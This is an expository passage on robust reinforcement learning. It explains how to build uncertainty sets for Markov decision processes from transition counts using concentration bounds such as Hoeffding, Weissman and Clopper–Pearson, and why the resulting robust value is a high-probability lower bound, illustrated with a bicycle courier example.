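# Learning uncertainty sets from data for robust reinforcement learning

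## Background: decisions under an estimated model

Robust reinforcement learning studies how an agent should act when its model of the environment is only an estimate. An agent is a program or person that makes a series of decisions, each of which brings a reward and changes the situation it faces next. If the agent knew the exact probability of each consequence of each action, it could compute the best course of action. In practice, it has only estimates based on records of past events, and these are likely to be less accurate when the records contain fewer events. The robust approach considers a set of models compatible with the records and looks for the course of action whose worst-case performance across the set is best.

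### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition model $P$. The transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state-action pair, which is a state together with one action available in it. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current pair, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

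A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and its value function $v(s)$ is that expected sum when the agent starts in state $s$. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$v(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s') \,\right].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give the central theorem about Markov decision processes, which is that this equation has exactly one solution and that a policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state. Such a policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

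Take a bicycle courier who earns 100 euros on a day when the bicycle works and nothing on a day when it is in the repair shop. Each morning the courier can check the chain, which costs 10 euros in lost jobs and rules out a breakdown. Without the check, the bicycle breaks down at the end of the day with probability $p$, spends the next day in the shop and then works again. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Always checking is worth $90/(1-0.9) = 900$ euros, counted from a working day. If the courier never checks, the value $v$ of a working day satisfies

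$$v = 100 + 0.9\,[(1-p)\,v + p \cdot 0.9\,v], \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{100}{0.1 + 0.09\,p}.$$

The courier does not know $p$, but has skipped the check on twenty days and had two breakdowns. The empirical model uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities, so $p$ is 0.1. In this model, never checking is worth 917 euros and the courier should skip the check. But checking becomes the better choice once $p$ exceeds about 0.12, and twenty days are far too few to distinguish 0.10 from 0.12. If $p$ is really 0.3, never checking is worth only 787 euros.

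### The worst case as an opponent

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models (many authors call it an ambiguity set). The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ that attains

$$\max_\pi \, \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \, R(\pi, P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the return of $\pi$ when $P$ governs the transitions. One can read this as a game. The agent commits to a policy, an adversary (often given the name "Nature") sees it and picks the model in $\mathcal{P}$ that hurts it most, and whatever the agent loses the adversary gains. The adversary is a device for computing a minimum, and nobody need believe that the environment is hostile. A policy's expected return under this worst model is its robust value.

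Satia and Lave studied problems of this form in 1973, but the present framework comes from two papers published in journals in 2005. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, first circulated as a technical report, identified the condition on the uncertainty set under which a version of the Bellman equation still holds. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observed that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities and showed that well-chosen uncertainty sets add almost no computation to finding a policy.

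In the robust Bellman equation, each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of candidate distributions over next states, and the average over next states gives way to the lowest average that any candidate $p$ allows:

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \, \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \, p \cdot v \,\right],$$

where $p \cdot v$ is short for $\sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s')$. The inner minimum moves probability away from states of high value towards states of low value, as far as the set permits. Suppose the courier regards every breakdown probability from 0 to 0.3 as possible. A day in the shop is worth less than a working day, so the minimum falls at 0.3, and the robust policy is to check the chain every morning, with a robust value of 900 euros. The caution has a price: if $p$ is in fact 0.1, the courier gives up 17 euros of value. If it is 0.3, the courier is 113 euros better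 off than with the policy that the empirical model recommends.

Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess at $v$, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the result as the new guess. To see why it converges, suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed $p$, the two bracketed quantities then differ by at most $\gamma d$, because both average over next states with the same weights. Taking the minimum over $p$ and then the maximum over $a$ preserves this bound. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$. Since $\gamma < 1$, the equation has only one solution, and the iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

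If the courier starts from zero in both states, the first round gives 100 for a working day and 0 for a day in the shop, and the second gives 180 and 90. The solution is 900 and 810, so the largest error falls from 900 to 810 and then to 720. After a hundred rounds it is below three cents. The agent can tell when to stop without knowing the solution. As Grand-Clément shows, once a round changes no entry by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the guess is within $\epsilon$ of the solution, and the policy that is best for that guess falls short of the best robust value by at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

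### Rectangularity

The robust equation minimises separately at every state-action pair. This is valid only if the adversary's choice at one pair never restricts its choice at another. A set that allows this is called rectangular, and it consists of all combinations of one distribution from each $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. The name fits the simplest case, in which two unknown numbers each range over their own interval and their possible values together fill a rectangle. Iyengar, who took the idea from work in economics on decisions with uncertain priors, describes rectangularity as a form of independence assumption.

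Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it splits one large minimisation over whole transition models into many small ones, each of which minimises a linear function of $p$ over a set of distributions for a single state-action pair. The separate minimisers together form a transition model that belongs to the uncertainty set. For sets that bound the relative entropy between $p$ and the observed frequencies (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), Iyengar finds that each small minimisation takes only modestly more computation than an ordinary average, typically by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

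Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance of successful communication is a weighted sum of the same two unknown reliabilities, with known weights. An adversary that respected this structure would have to choose one pair of reliabilities for the whole map. With a rectangular set, it can make the first channel poor at one position and good at the next, even though no rover could face that combination.

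Even if a set is not rectangular, one can still write its robust Bellman equation, and value iteration still converges. But it converges to the robust value of a larger, rectangular set, which may be lower than the robust value of the original set. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the correct optimal value for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set is rectangular, or becomes rectangular once one adds all mixtures of its members.

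Solving the problem exactly for general sets is NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in a 2013 paper, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Even computing the robust value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, and a proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors shows why. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic NP-hard problem. Given $n$ places with one-way roads between some of them, the problem is to decide whether a round trip can visit every place exactly once. In the proof, each place becomes a state with a single action, and the reward is 1 at the starting place and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every transition model that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities of arriving at any given place, summed over all starting states of the transition, equal 1.

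The adversary makes the traveller's visits to the start as rare as possible. The condition on arrivals caps the average time between visits at $n$ steps, so the worst-case discounted return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, with equality exactly when the round trip exists. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also quickly determine whether the round trip exists. The difficulty comes from the condition on arrivals, which links the transitions out of different states, even though the set in this proof is convex and has a short description in linear constraints.

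With a general uncertainty set, a policy can also benefit from memory. Suppose that one of two buttons leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and that the set contains both possibilities. In the worst case, a policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, while a policy with memory can try one button and use the result on every later visit. This set is not rectangular, because the effect of one button determines the effect of the other. For rectangular sets, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, even among policies with memory.

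Rectangularity in Iyengar's formulation also lets the adversary pick a new distribution each time the agent returns to the same state-action pair. This seems to describe estimation error poorly, because the true probabilities are unknown but fixed. However, Iyengar proves that if the policy does not change over time, its robust value is the same whether the distribution can vary between visits or must stay constant.

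### What a confidence interval means

So far we have assumed the uncertainty set, as with the courier's range from 0 to 0.3. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui report that even with a crudely guessed level of uncertainty, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one. But the worst case is what a robust strategy optimises, and we don't know how likely a guessed set is to contain the true model. The basic statistical tool for constructing a set with a stated probability of containing it is the confidence interval.

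Let $p$ be an unknown probability and $D$ the data that someone will collect. A confidence interval at level $1-\delta$ is a rule for computing two endpoints $L(D)$ and $U(D)$ from the data such that, whatever the value of $p$,

$$\Pr_D\left[\, L(D) \le p \le U(D) \,\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The unknown $p$ is a fixed number, while the endpoints of the interval are random because they depend on the data $D$. If a thousand couriers with identical bicycles each recorded twenty days without a check, they would count different numbers of breakdowns and compute different intervals. At the 95% level, one should expect at least 950 of those intervals to contain $p$. Any single computed interval either contains $p$ or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that $p$ lies in that interval, although it is commonly misread that way.

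That reading is Bayesian. It treats the unknown quantity as random and needs a prior distribution for it. Petrik and Russell (2019) make this distinction for the robust setting in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. A Bayesian guarantee holds for the observed dataset and treats the transition model as random, while a frequentist guarantee holds for a fixed transition model and treats the dataset as random.

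For two breakdowns in twenty days, the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for yes-or-no counts, gives a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.32 for the daily breakdown probability. The courier's assumed range was therefore close to this interval, and the better choice changes at a probability near 0.12, well inside it.

A transition model contains many unknown probabilities, and the same definition extends from an interval for one of them to a region for all of them together. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use such a region in an earlier working paper, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010). From a history of observations, they derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability chosen in advance, then compute the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. With at least the same confidence, the policy's actual performance is no worse than that worst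 case.

Robust decisions depend on the uncertainty set, which the agent must build using only counts of how often each state-action pair occurred in the data and how often each next state followed. Some pairs may have thousands of observations and others none. The set must contain the true transition model with a stated probability and be small enough for its worst case to be a useful guide to action.

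## From counts to a set of plausible models

A transition consists of a state, an action and a next state. Each time the state-action pair occurs, the transition happens with a fixed but unknown probability $p$. If the pair occurred $n$ times, the observed frequency $\hat p$ is the number of times the transition happened divided by $n$. Constructing an uncertainty set starts with a bound on how far $\hat p$ can be from $p$.

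### One transition probability

The usual statement is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 for sums of independent bounded quantities. Okamoto had already proved the case of yes-or-no outcomes in 1959, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. For $n$ independent observations and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

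$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\,\right] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof first bounds the probability that the frequency $\hat p$ exceeds $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. For any $\lambda > 0$, this happens exactly when $e^{\lambda n(\hat p - p)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. A non-negative quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. Because the observations are independent, the mean of $e^{\lambda n(\hat p - p)}$ is a product of $n$ equal factors, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The probability of an excess of $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - n\lambda\varepsilon}$. This bound is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for a shortfall, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

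To turn the inequality into a confidence interval, fix the acceptable probability of error $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$:

$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta \;\Longleftrightarrow\; 2n\varepsilon^2 = \ln\frac{2}{\delta} \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the frequency $\hat p$ lies within this $\varepsilon$ of $p$, so the interval from $\hat p - \varepsilon$ to $\hat p + \varepsilon$, cut off at 0 and 1, contains $p$. This guarantee holds for every $p$ because the bound does not involve $p$.

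For the courier's two breakdowns in twenty days, Hoeffding's inequality with $\delta = 0.05$ gives a half-width of 0.30 and an interval from 0 to 0.40. This is more conservative than the Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data, which ended at 0.32. Halving the half-width takes four times as many observations. A half-width of 0.02, roughly what it takes to distinguish 0.10 from 0.12, would need 4,612 days without a check, or more than twelve years.

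The calculation assumes that the observations are independent, that $p$ stays the same throughout, and that $n$ does not depend on the outcomes. An agent that checks its data repeatedly and stops collecting it once the result is favorable violates the last assumption and needs the wider intervals described in a later section.

### All transitions at once

Containment requires every interval to be right at the same time. If each of a thousand intervals fails with probability 0.05, about fifty of them will miss on average. The standard remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. With $N$ transitions in the model, one gives each interval a share $\delta/N$ of the error budget. The total probability of any miss is then at most $\delta$, and the half-width for a pair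 seen $n$ times becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The uncertainty set for the pair consists of all distributions whose probabilities each lie in their intervals. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) describe it as a box intersected with the probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A Markov decision process with such a box at every pair is called an interval MDP, or bounded-parameter MDP. It is rectangular because the intervals at one pair do not restrict the probabilities at another.

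A problem with three states and two actions, in which any state can follow any other, has $3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$ transitions. Suppose that $\delta = 0.05$ and that one state-action pair has occurred 100 times, with the three next states following 10, 30 and 60 times. Then $\ln(2 \times 18/0.05) = \ln 720 = 6.58$, and the half-width is $\sqrt{6.58/200} = 0.181$. The intervals are 0 to 0.281, 0.119 to 0.481, and 0.419 to 0.781. The upper ends add up to 1.54, so no distribution can reach all of them, and the adversary must lower one probability to raise another.

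Dividing the budget widens each interval only slowly as $N$ grows, because the half-width depends on $N$ only through a logarithm. With 100 observations, the half-width would be 0.136 for a single transition and 0.296 for a million transitions, a little over twice as wide. Schnitzer and colleagues nevertheless count this division among the main reasons why learning robust policies for large environments takes so much data. Each pair needs somewhat more observations than it would alone, and a large environment has many pairs.

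A little of the loss can be recovered when the samples at different pairs are independent. The probability that the intervals are correct at every pair is then the product of the probabilities for each pair, so in the example above each pair may fail with probability $1-(1-\delta)^{1/6}$ instead of $\delta/6$. This raises the allowed failure probability from 0.00833 to 0.00851, which hardly changes the intervals.

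### One bound for the whole distribution

The intervals treat each next state separately, although the probabilities must sum to 1. An alternative is to bound the total error of a pair's distribution. The $L_1$ distance between the empirical distribution $\hat p$ and the true distribution $p$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. It is twice the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is never more than 2. In a technical report of 2003 from Hewlett-Packard Labs, Weissman and four coauthors showed that for $S$ possible next states

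$$\Pr\left[\,\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\,\right] \le (2^S - 2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This form of the bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The excess of a group of next states is its observed frequency minus its true probability. The group with the largest excess contains exactly the states that occurred more often than their true probabilities predict. Because excesses and shortfalls cancel over all states, this group's excess is half the $L_1$ distance. The distance can therefore reach $\varepsilon$ only if some group has an excess of at least $\varepsilon/2$. Whether the next state falls in a given group is again a coin toss, so that group has such an excess with probability at most $e^{-2n(\varepsilon/2)^2} = e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. The empty group and the group of all states never have an excess, so a union bound over the other $2^S-2$ groups gives the result.

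With $A$ actions there are $SA$ pairs, each with a share $\delta/(SA)$ of the budget. Solving for $\varepsilon$ as before gives the radius

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^S-2)\,SA}{\delta}}.$$

The uncertainty set is then the $L_1$ ball of all distributions within this distance of the empirical one. Since $\ln(2^S-2)$ is close to $0.69\,S$, the term in $S$ dominates the logarithm as $S$ grows, and the radius becomes roughly $1.18\sqrt{S/n}$. To keep the radius constant, the number of observations per state-action pair must grow in proportion to $S$. The number of pairs also grows with $S$, so the whole dataset must grow about quadratically, as Petrik and Russell point out.

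Most of this growth reflects real estimation error rather than a weakness of the proof. If all $S$ next states are equally likely and $n$ is large compared with $S$, the typical $L_1$ distance between the empirical and true distributions is itself about $0.8\sqrt{S/n}$. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) derives a tighter $L_1$ bound for large $S$ by using the relative entropy between the two distributions. It shows that for equally likely outcomes and $n \ge 15S$, the relative entropy has a mean of order $S/n$ but a standard deviation of order at most $\sqrt{S}/n$. With many outcomes, the error is therefore almost always close to its average size, so accepting a higher risk of failure shrinks the set very little. With 50 states, two actions and 100 observations, raising $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces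 Weissman's radius only from 0.92 to 0.89. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) sharpens an older bound of this kind for finite sets of outcomes and extends it to countably infinite ones.

In the three-state example, the radius is $\sqrt{2 \times 6.58/100} = 0.363$, exactly twice the half-width of the intervals, because $2^3 - 2 = 2 \times 3$. The six groups of next states are the three single states and the three pairs, and an excess in a pair is a shortfall in the state left out. The union bound therefore covers the same six events as it does for the intervals, where each of the three frequencies may be too high or too low. The resulting sets are also identical. Because the three differences sum to zero, the largest in absolute value balances the other two, so the $L_1$ distance is always twice the size of that difference. The distance is at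 most 0.363 exactly when every probability is within 0.181 of its observed frequency.

With more successors, the two constructions diverge. The following values are for two actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 observations of the pair, when every state can follow:

| States | Half-width of each interval | $L_1$ radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.363 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.212 | 0.508 | 2.4 |
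| 50 | 0.247 | 0.919 | 3.7 |

Although the intervals widen slowly, the box is not necessarily the smaller set. Suppose that each of ten next states was observed ten times. The adversary can move about 25 per cent of the total probability within the $L_1$ ball, but 64 per cent within the box, by raising the probabilities of three states to their upper limits and lowering the others. However, the ball allows the probability of a single state to rise by 0.254, and the box by only 0.212. Neither set therefore contains the other, and which gives the higher robust value depends on how the values of the next states are spread. With 100 observations, the $L_1$ radius exceeds 2 once the number of states reaches 276, and the ball then contains every distribution.

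### Sharper intervals for a single probability

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of observations and the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, not the observed frequency. But a frequency varies most when $p$ is one half and much less when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.09 at $p = 0.1$. Several other intervals use this difference in variance.

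The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the count. Suppose the transition happened $k$ times in $n$ trials. The lower endpoint is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability $\delta/2$, and the upper endpoint is the value at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have probability $\delta/2$. The interval contains the true transition probability $p$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the value of $p$. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual probability is often higher.

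Wilson's score interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one. Its endpoints are the two values of $p$ that lie $z$ standard errors from the observed frequency, where $z$ comes from the normal distribution and the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A continuity correction widens the interval to account for treating whole-number counts as continuous.

The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, estimates the variance from the data. Its half-width is $\sqrt{2V\ln(4/\delta)/n} + 7\ln(4/\delta)/(3(n-1))$, where $V$ is the sample variance. The second term pays for not knowing the variance in advance, and it is large unless $n$ is large. (Bernstein's original inequality needs the true variance. If one inserts its upper limit of 0.25, the result is no better than Hoeffding's at any useful confidence level.)

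The table below shows the results of these methods for the next state that occurred 10 times in 100, using the example's error share of $0.05/18$.

| Method | Interval | Containment at the stated level |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.281 | for every $p$ |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.032 to 0.220 | for every $p$ |
| Wilson, corrected | 0.038 to 0.231 | slightly too low for some $p$ near 0 or 1 |
| Wilson, uncorrected | 0.041 to 0.225 | only on average over $p$ |
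| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 0.386 | for every $p$ |

At this frequency, the empirical Bernstein interval becomes narrower than Hoeffding's only after about 640 observations. For frequencies near one half it never does.

An average guarantee is too weak for an uncertainty set. It ensures only that the interval would contain $p$ often enough if $p$ were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But the true transition probabilities are fixed, and many of the important ones, such as those of rare failures, are close to 0. The textbook interval, which extends $z$ estimated standard errors on either side of the observed frequency, can perform badly there. If a failure has probability 0.01, then 100 observations contain no failures with probability about 0.37. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. The interval therefore misses the true value at least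 that often, at any nominal confidence level.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) stated in *What Are the Odds?* that the corrected Wilson interval achieves its nominal level for every $p$, and they used it in their main experiments. Budde and colleagues, who include all three of them, later classed it as unsound because its coverage falls short at high confidence levels when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The union bound requires very high confidence from each interval, so although the shortfall is slight, the corrected Wilson interval cannot be used to prove containment. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval.

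The gain over Hoeffding also depends on the confidence level. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate that Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445 observations and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that for high precision, the ratio of the observations needed with Hoeffding to those needed with corrected Wilson approaches $2\ln(2/\delta)/z^2$ in the worst case, where the frequency is one half. This ratio is 1.9 for $\delta = 0.05$, but 1.5 for the share of $0.05/18$ in the example and 1.2 for a share of one in a million. A sharper interval therefore saves proportionally fewer observations per transition in models with more transitions, because each transition gets a smaller share of $\delta$.

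### Unobserved pairs and known successors

If a pair never occurred in the data, its uncertainty set contains every distribution over the states, because every interval runs from 0 to 1 and the $L_1$ radius is infinite. The first few observations don't shrink the set either. In the three-state example, the half-width is still above 1 after three observations, so the set starts to shrink only with the fourth.

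An agent may know which next states are possible even if it does not know how likely they are. For example, a courier knows that a working bicycle will be either working or in the shop tomorrow. All other next states have probability 0, so the set for an unobserved state-action pair contains only the distributions over the possible next states. An action with one possible next state needs no data. With two, a single interval is enough, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. In this case Weissman's bound and Hoeffding's inequality give the same set.

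The reduction is largest in models with many states and few successors per pair. In the earlier table, the problem with 50 states and 100 observations had an $L_1$ radius of 0.919. If the agent knows that each pair has only three possible successors, the factor $2^{50}-2$ becomes $2^3-2$, and the radius falls to 0.433.

Without such knowledge, states that have never occurred remain possible. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) handle this in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* by computing only lower limits for the observed transitions and leaving the rest of the probability unassigned. In one of their examples, an action leads to the goal once in five trials and to a dead end four times. With an error probability of 0.1 per transition, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 0.48, so the lower limits are 0 for the goal and 0.32 for the dead end.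 The remaining 0.68 could lead to any state. They compute an upper bound on the chance of success by assuming that all of it reaches the goal, and a lower bound by assuming that none of it does.

They ran their algorithm for thirty minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems, with and without knowledge of the number of successors of each pair, and measured the width of the interval for the probability of reaching a goal. The width was below 0.1 on all 16 problems with this knowledge, but on only six without it. On a model of a consensus protocol, which the algorithm explored completely in both cases, the width was 0.009 with the knowledge and 0.171 without it. Tighter bounds on the unassigned probability explain only part of the difference, because knowing the number of successors also lets the algorithm detect without statistical tests that a simulated run is caught in a loop.

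One can sometimes infer the possible successors from the data. If every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, a given successor stays unseen through $n$ observations with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. For $p_{\min} = 0.05$, this bound falls below 1 per cent after 90 observations. The inference uses part of the error budget and requires a reliable value of $p_{\min}$. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell simply treated every transition missing from the data as impossible when they built the Hoeffding-based sets. This makes the sets smaller, but they fail to contain the true transition probabilities whenever a possible successor is missing from the data.

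### How many samples the improvements save

Meggendorfer and colleagues tested better intervals and structural knowledge together. Their field, statistical model checking, uses simulation to estimate the probability that a system does something specified in advance. Here they estimated the highest probability of eventually reaching a goal state under any policy. Their baseline was the construction described above, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to every transition and divides the error budget equally. They assumed that the possible successors of every state-action pair are known.

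Several of their methods use the graph of possible transitions to reduce the number of probabilities that need estimating. The graph alone identifies the states from which the agent can reach the goal with certainty and those from which it cannot reach the goal at all, so the outgoing probabilities of these states do not matter. The probabilities inside an end component do not matter either. An end component is a group of states that the agent can stay in forever while still being able to get from any of them to any other. All states in the group have the same chance of reaching the goal, so only the exits need estimates. If a state can be entered through only one transition, one can estimate the product of that transition's probability and the next one's directly, instead of estimating each separately.

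In a first comparison, they calculated how many samples would be enough, in the worst case, to estimate all transition probabilities of a model to a given precision. They used models from a standard benchmark collection and a model of a Mars rover, and set $\delta$ to 0.1. This comparison separates the causes:

| Change to the baseline | Reduction in samples, lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
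| Clopper–Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 1.20 to 1.44 times | 1.28 |
| Corrected Wilson instead of Hoeffding | 1.20 to 1.44 times | 1.29 |
| One interval for two successors | 1.00 to 1.09 times | 1.05 |
| Independence between pairs | 1.00 to 1.01 times | 1.01 |
| Merging end components | 1.00 to 1.61 times | 1.00 |
| Merging chains of transitions | 1.00 to 2.01 times | 1.23 |
| All of these together, with corrected Wilson | 1.22 to 3.09 times | 1.75 |
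| The same, plus knowledge of the goal | 1.60 to 1,579 times | 91 |

Better intervals reduce the number of samples needed by a sixth to a third. The very large reductions occur only when the algorithm is given the goal and can ignore every probability that does not affect the chance of reaching it.

The second comparison used simulated data. For each of nine problems, they collected a fixed set of runs, computed an interval for the chance of reaching the goal with the baseline method, and then looked for the smallest part of the same data from which the improved method gave an interval at least as narrow. The reduction ranged from 2 times to 134 times, and was more than tenfold in six of the nine problems. In the most extreme case, a model of a protocol by which devices choose network addresses, 455 runs did the work of 61,140. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025) also report savings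 of up to two orders of magnitude in the published version, *What are the odds?*

These results are for all improvements combined, so they do not show how much each one contributed. Based on the worst-case figures, structure seems to have contributed most, but these figures understate the value of better intervals because they assume a frequency of one half, where the intervals are widest. In a model of a wireless network, most transitions spread evenly over 16 successors, so each frequency is close to 0.06. At such frequencies, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are much narrower, while Hoeffding's stay the same. Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the measured saving on that model was about 14-fold, compared with the roughly 4-fold saving predicted by the worst-case calculation.

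Clopper–Pearson intervals can replace Hoeffding intervals in any robust Markov decision process with a box of intervals. The structural savings depend more on the objective. When rewards are discounted, as they are for the courier, the time the agent takes to leave an end component affects the return, so the states inside it can differ in value and their transition probabilities must be estimated.

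## Why the worst case over the set is a lower bound

If the uncertainty set contains the true transition model, a policy's worst return over the set cannot be higher than its true return. The set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$, so this worst return, called the robust value, is a certificate, meaning a lower bound on the true return, computed from data, that holds with at least that probability. The certificate's value depends on how far the adversary can lower the return by choosing a model from the set, and its validity depends on how the data were generated.

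### The worst distribution in an $L_1$ ball

The robust Bellman equation requires the lowest average next-state value at every state-action pair, and for an $L_1$ ball a short procedure finds it. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) gives the version that finds the highest average, because it studies an agent that explores by assuming the best model in the set. Swapping the roles of high-value and low-value next states gives the adversary's version, which finds the lowest average.

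To find the distribution in the ball with the lowest average value, we start from the observed frequencies and add half the radius to the probability of the lowest-value next state, or less if that would take it above 1. The amount is half the radius because the $L_1$ distance is twice the probability moved. To make the probabilities sum to 1 again, we remove the same amount from the highest-value next state, continuing with the second highest if the first reaches zero, and so on. Placing any of the added probability on a different state would raise the average, and so would removing probability from a lower-value state while a higher-value one still has some left.

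In the earlier example with three next states and 100 observations, the frequencies were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the radius was 0.363. Suppose these states are worth 0, 50 and 100. The average under the observed frequencies is 75. The adversary moves 0.181 of probability from the third state to the first, which gives the distribution 0.281, 0.3 and 0.419 and lowers the average to 56.9. If the values are reversed, so that the rarest state is worth 100 and the most common is worth 0, the average starts at 25. The adversary then moves all 0.1 from the best state and 0.081 from the middle state to the worst one, which lowers the average to 10.9.

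The worst distribution depends on the order of the next-state values, which change from one round of robust value iteration to the next, so the algorithm recomputes it for every state-action pair in every round. Most of the computation is sorting the next states by value, so the computing time per pair grows only slightly faster than the number of next states.

### From containment to a certificate

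Let $p^*_{s,a}$ be the true distribution over next states for the pair $(s,a)$, and fix a policy $\pi$ that takes action $a=\pi(s)$ in state $s$. The true Bellman update of a value function $v$ under this policy, and its robust counterpart, are

$$(T^\pi v)(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, p^*_{s,a}\cdot v, \qquad (\hat T^\pi v)(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)} p\cdot v.$$

Petrik and Russell derive the lower bound from these two updates. Their argument has five steps:

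1. For each state-action pair, the recorded next states are independent draws from one fixed distribution, $p^*_{s,a}$.
2. A concentration inequality then ensures that each pair's set misses $p^*_{s,a}$ with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$. By the union bound, all the sets contain their true distributions with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. When they do, the minimum over $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is at most the average under $p^*_{s,a}$. The robust update is therefore never above the true one, whatever $v$ is.
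4. It follows that the robust value function $\hat v^\pi$ is no higher than the true value function $v^\pi$ in any state.
5. The last two steps hold for every policy, so on any dataset for which containment holds, they hold for all policies at once.

Chance enters only in the first two steps. Once containment holds, the rest is arithmetic.

The fourth step is Petrik and Russell's Lemma 3.1. Let $d(s)$ be the amount by which the robust value of state $s$ exceeds its true value. Each value function reproduces itself under its own update, and replacing the robust update with the true one can only increase the result. With $a=\pi(s)$, this gives

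$$d(s) \le \left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, p^*_{s,a}\cdot \hat v^\pi\,\right] - \left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, p^*_{s,a}\cdot v^\pi\,\right] = \gamma\, p^*_{s,a}\cdot d.$$

Let $m$ be the largest value of $d$ over all states. The right-hand side is $\gamma$ times an average of values of $d$, so it is at most $\gamma m$. Hence $m \le \gamma m$, and because $\gamma$ is less than 1, $m$ cannot be positive.

Their Theorem 3.2 applies this to $L_1$ balls with a radius from Weissman's bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the datasets, $\hat v^\pi \le v^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$, so the optimal robust value is a lower bound on the robust policy's true value. The theorem assumes the rewards are known. If the agent must estimate them too, it also needs confidence intervals for the rewards, and part of $\delta$ must be reserved for the chance that those intervals fail. Strehl and Littman reserve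 half.

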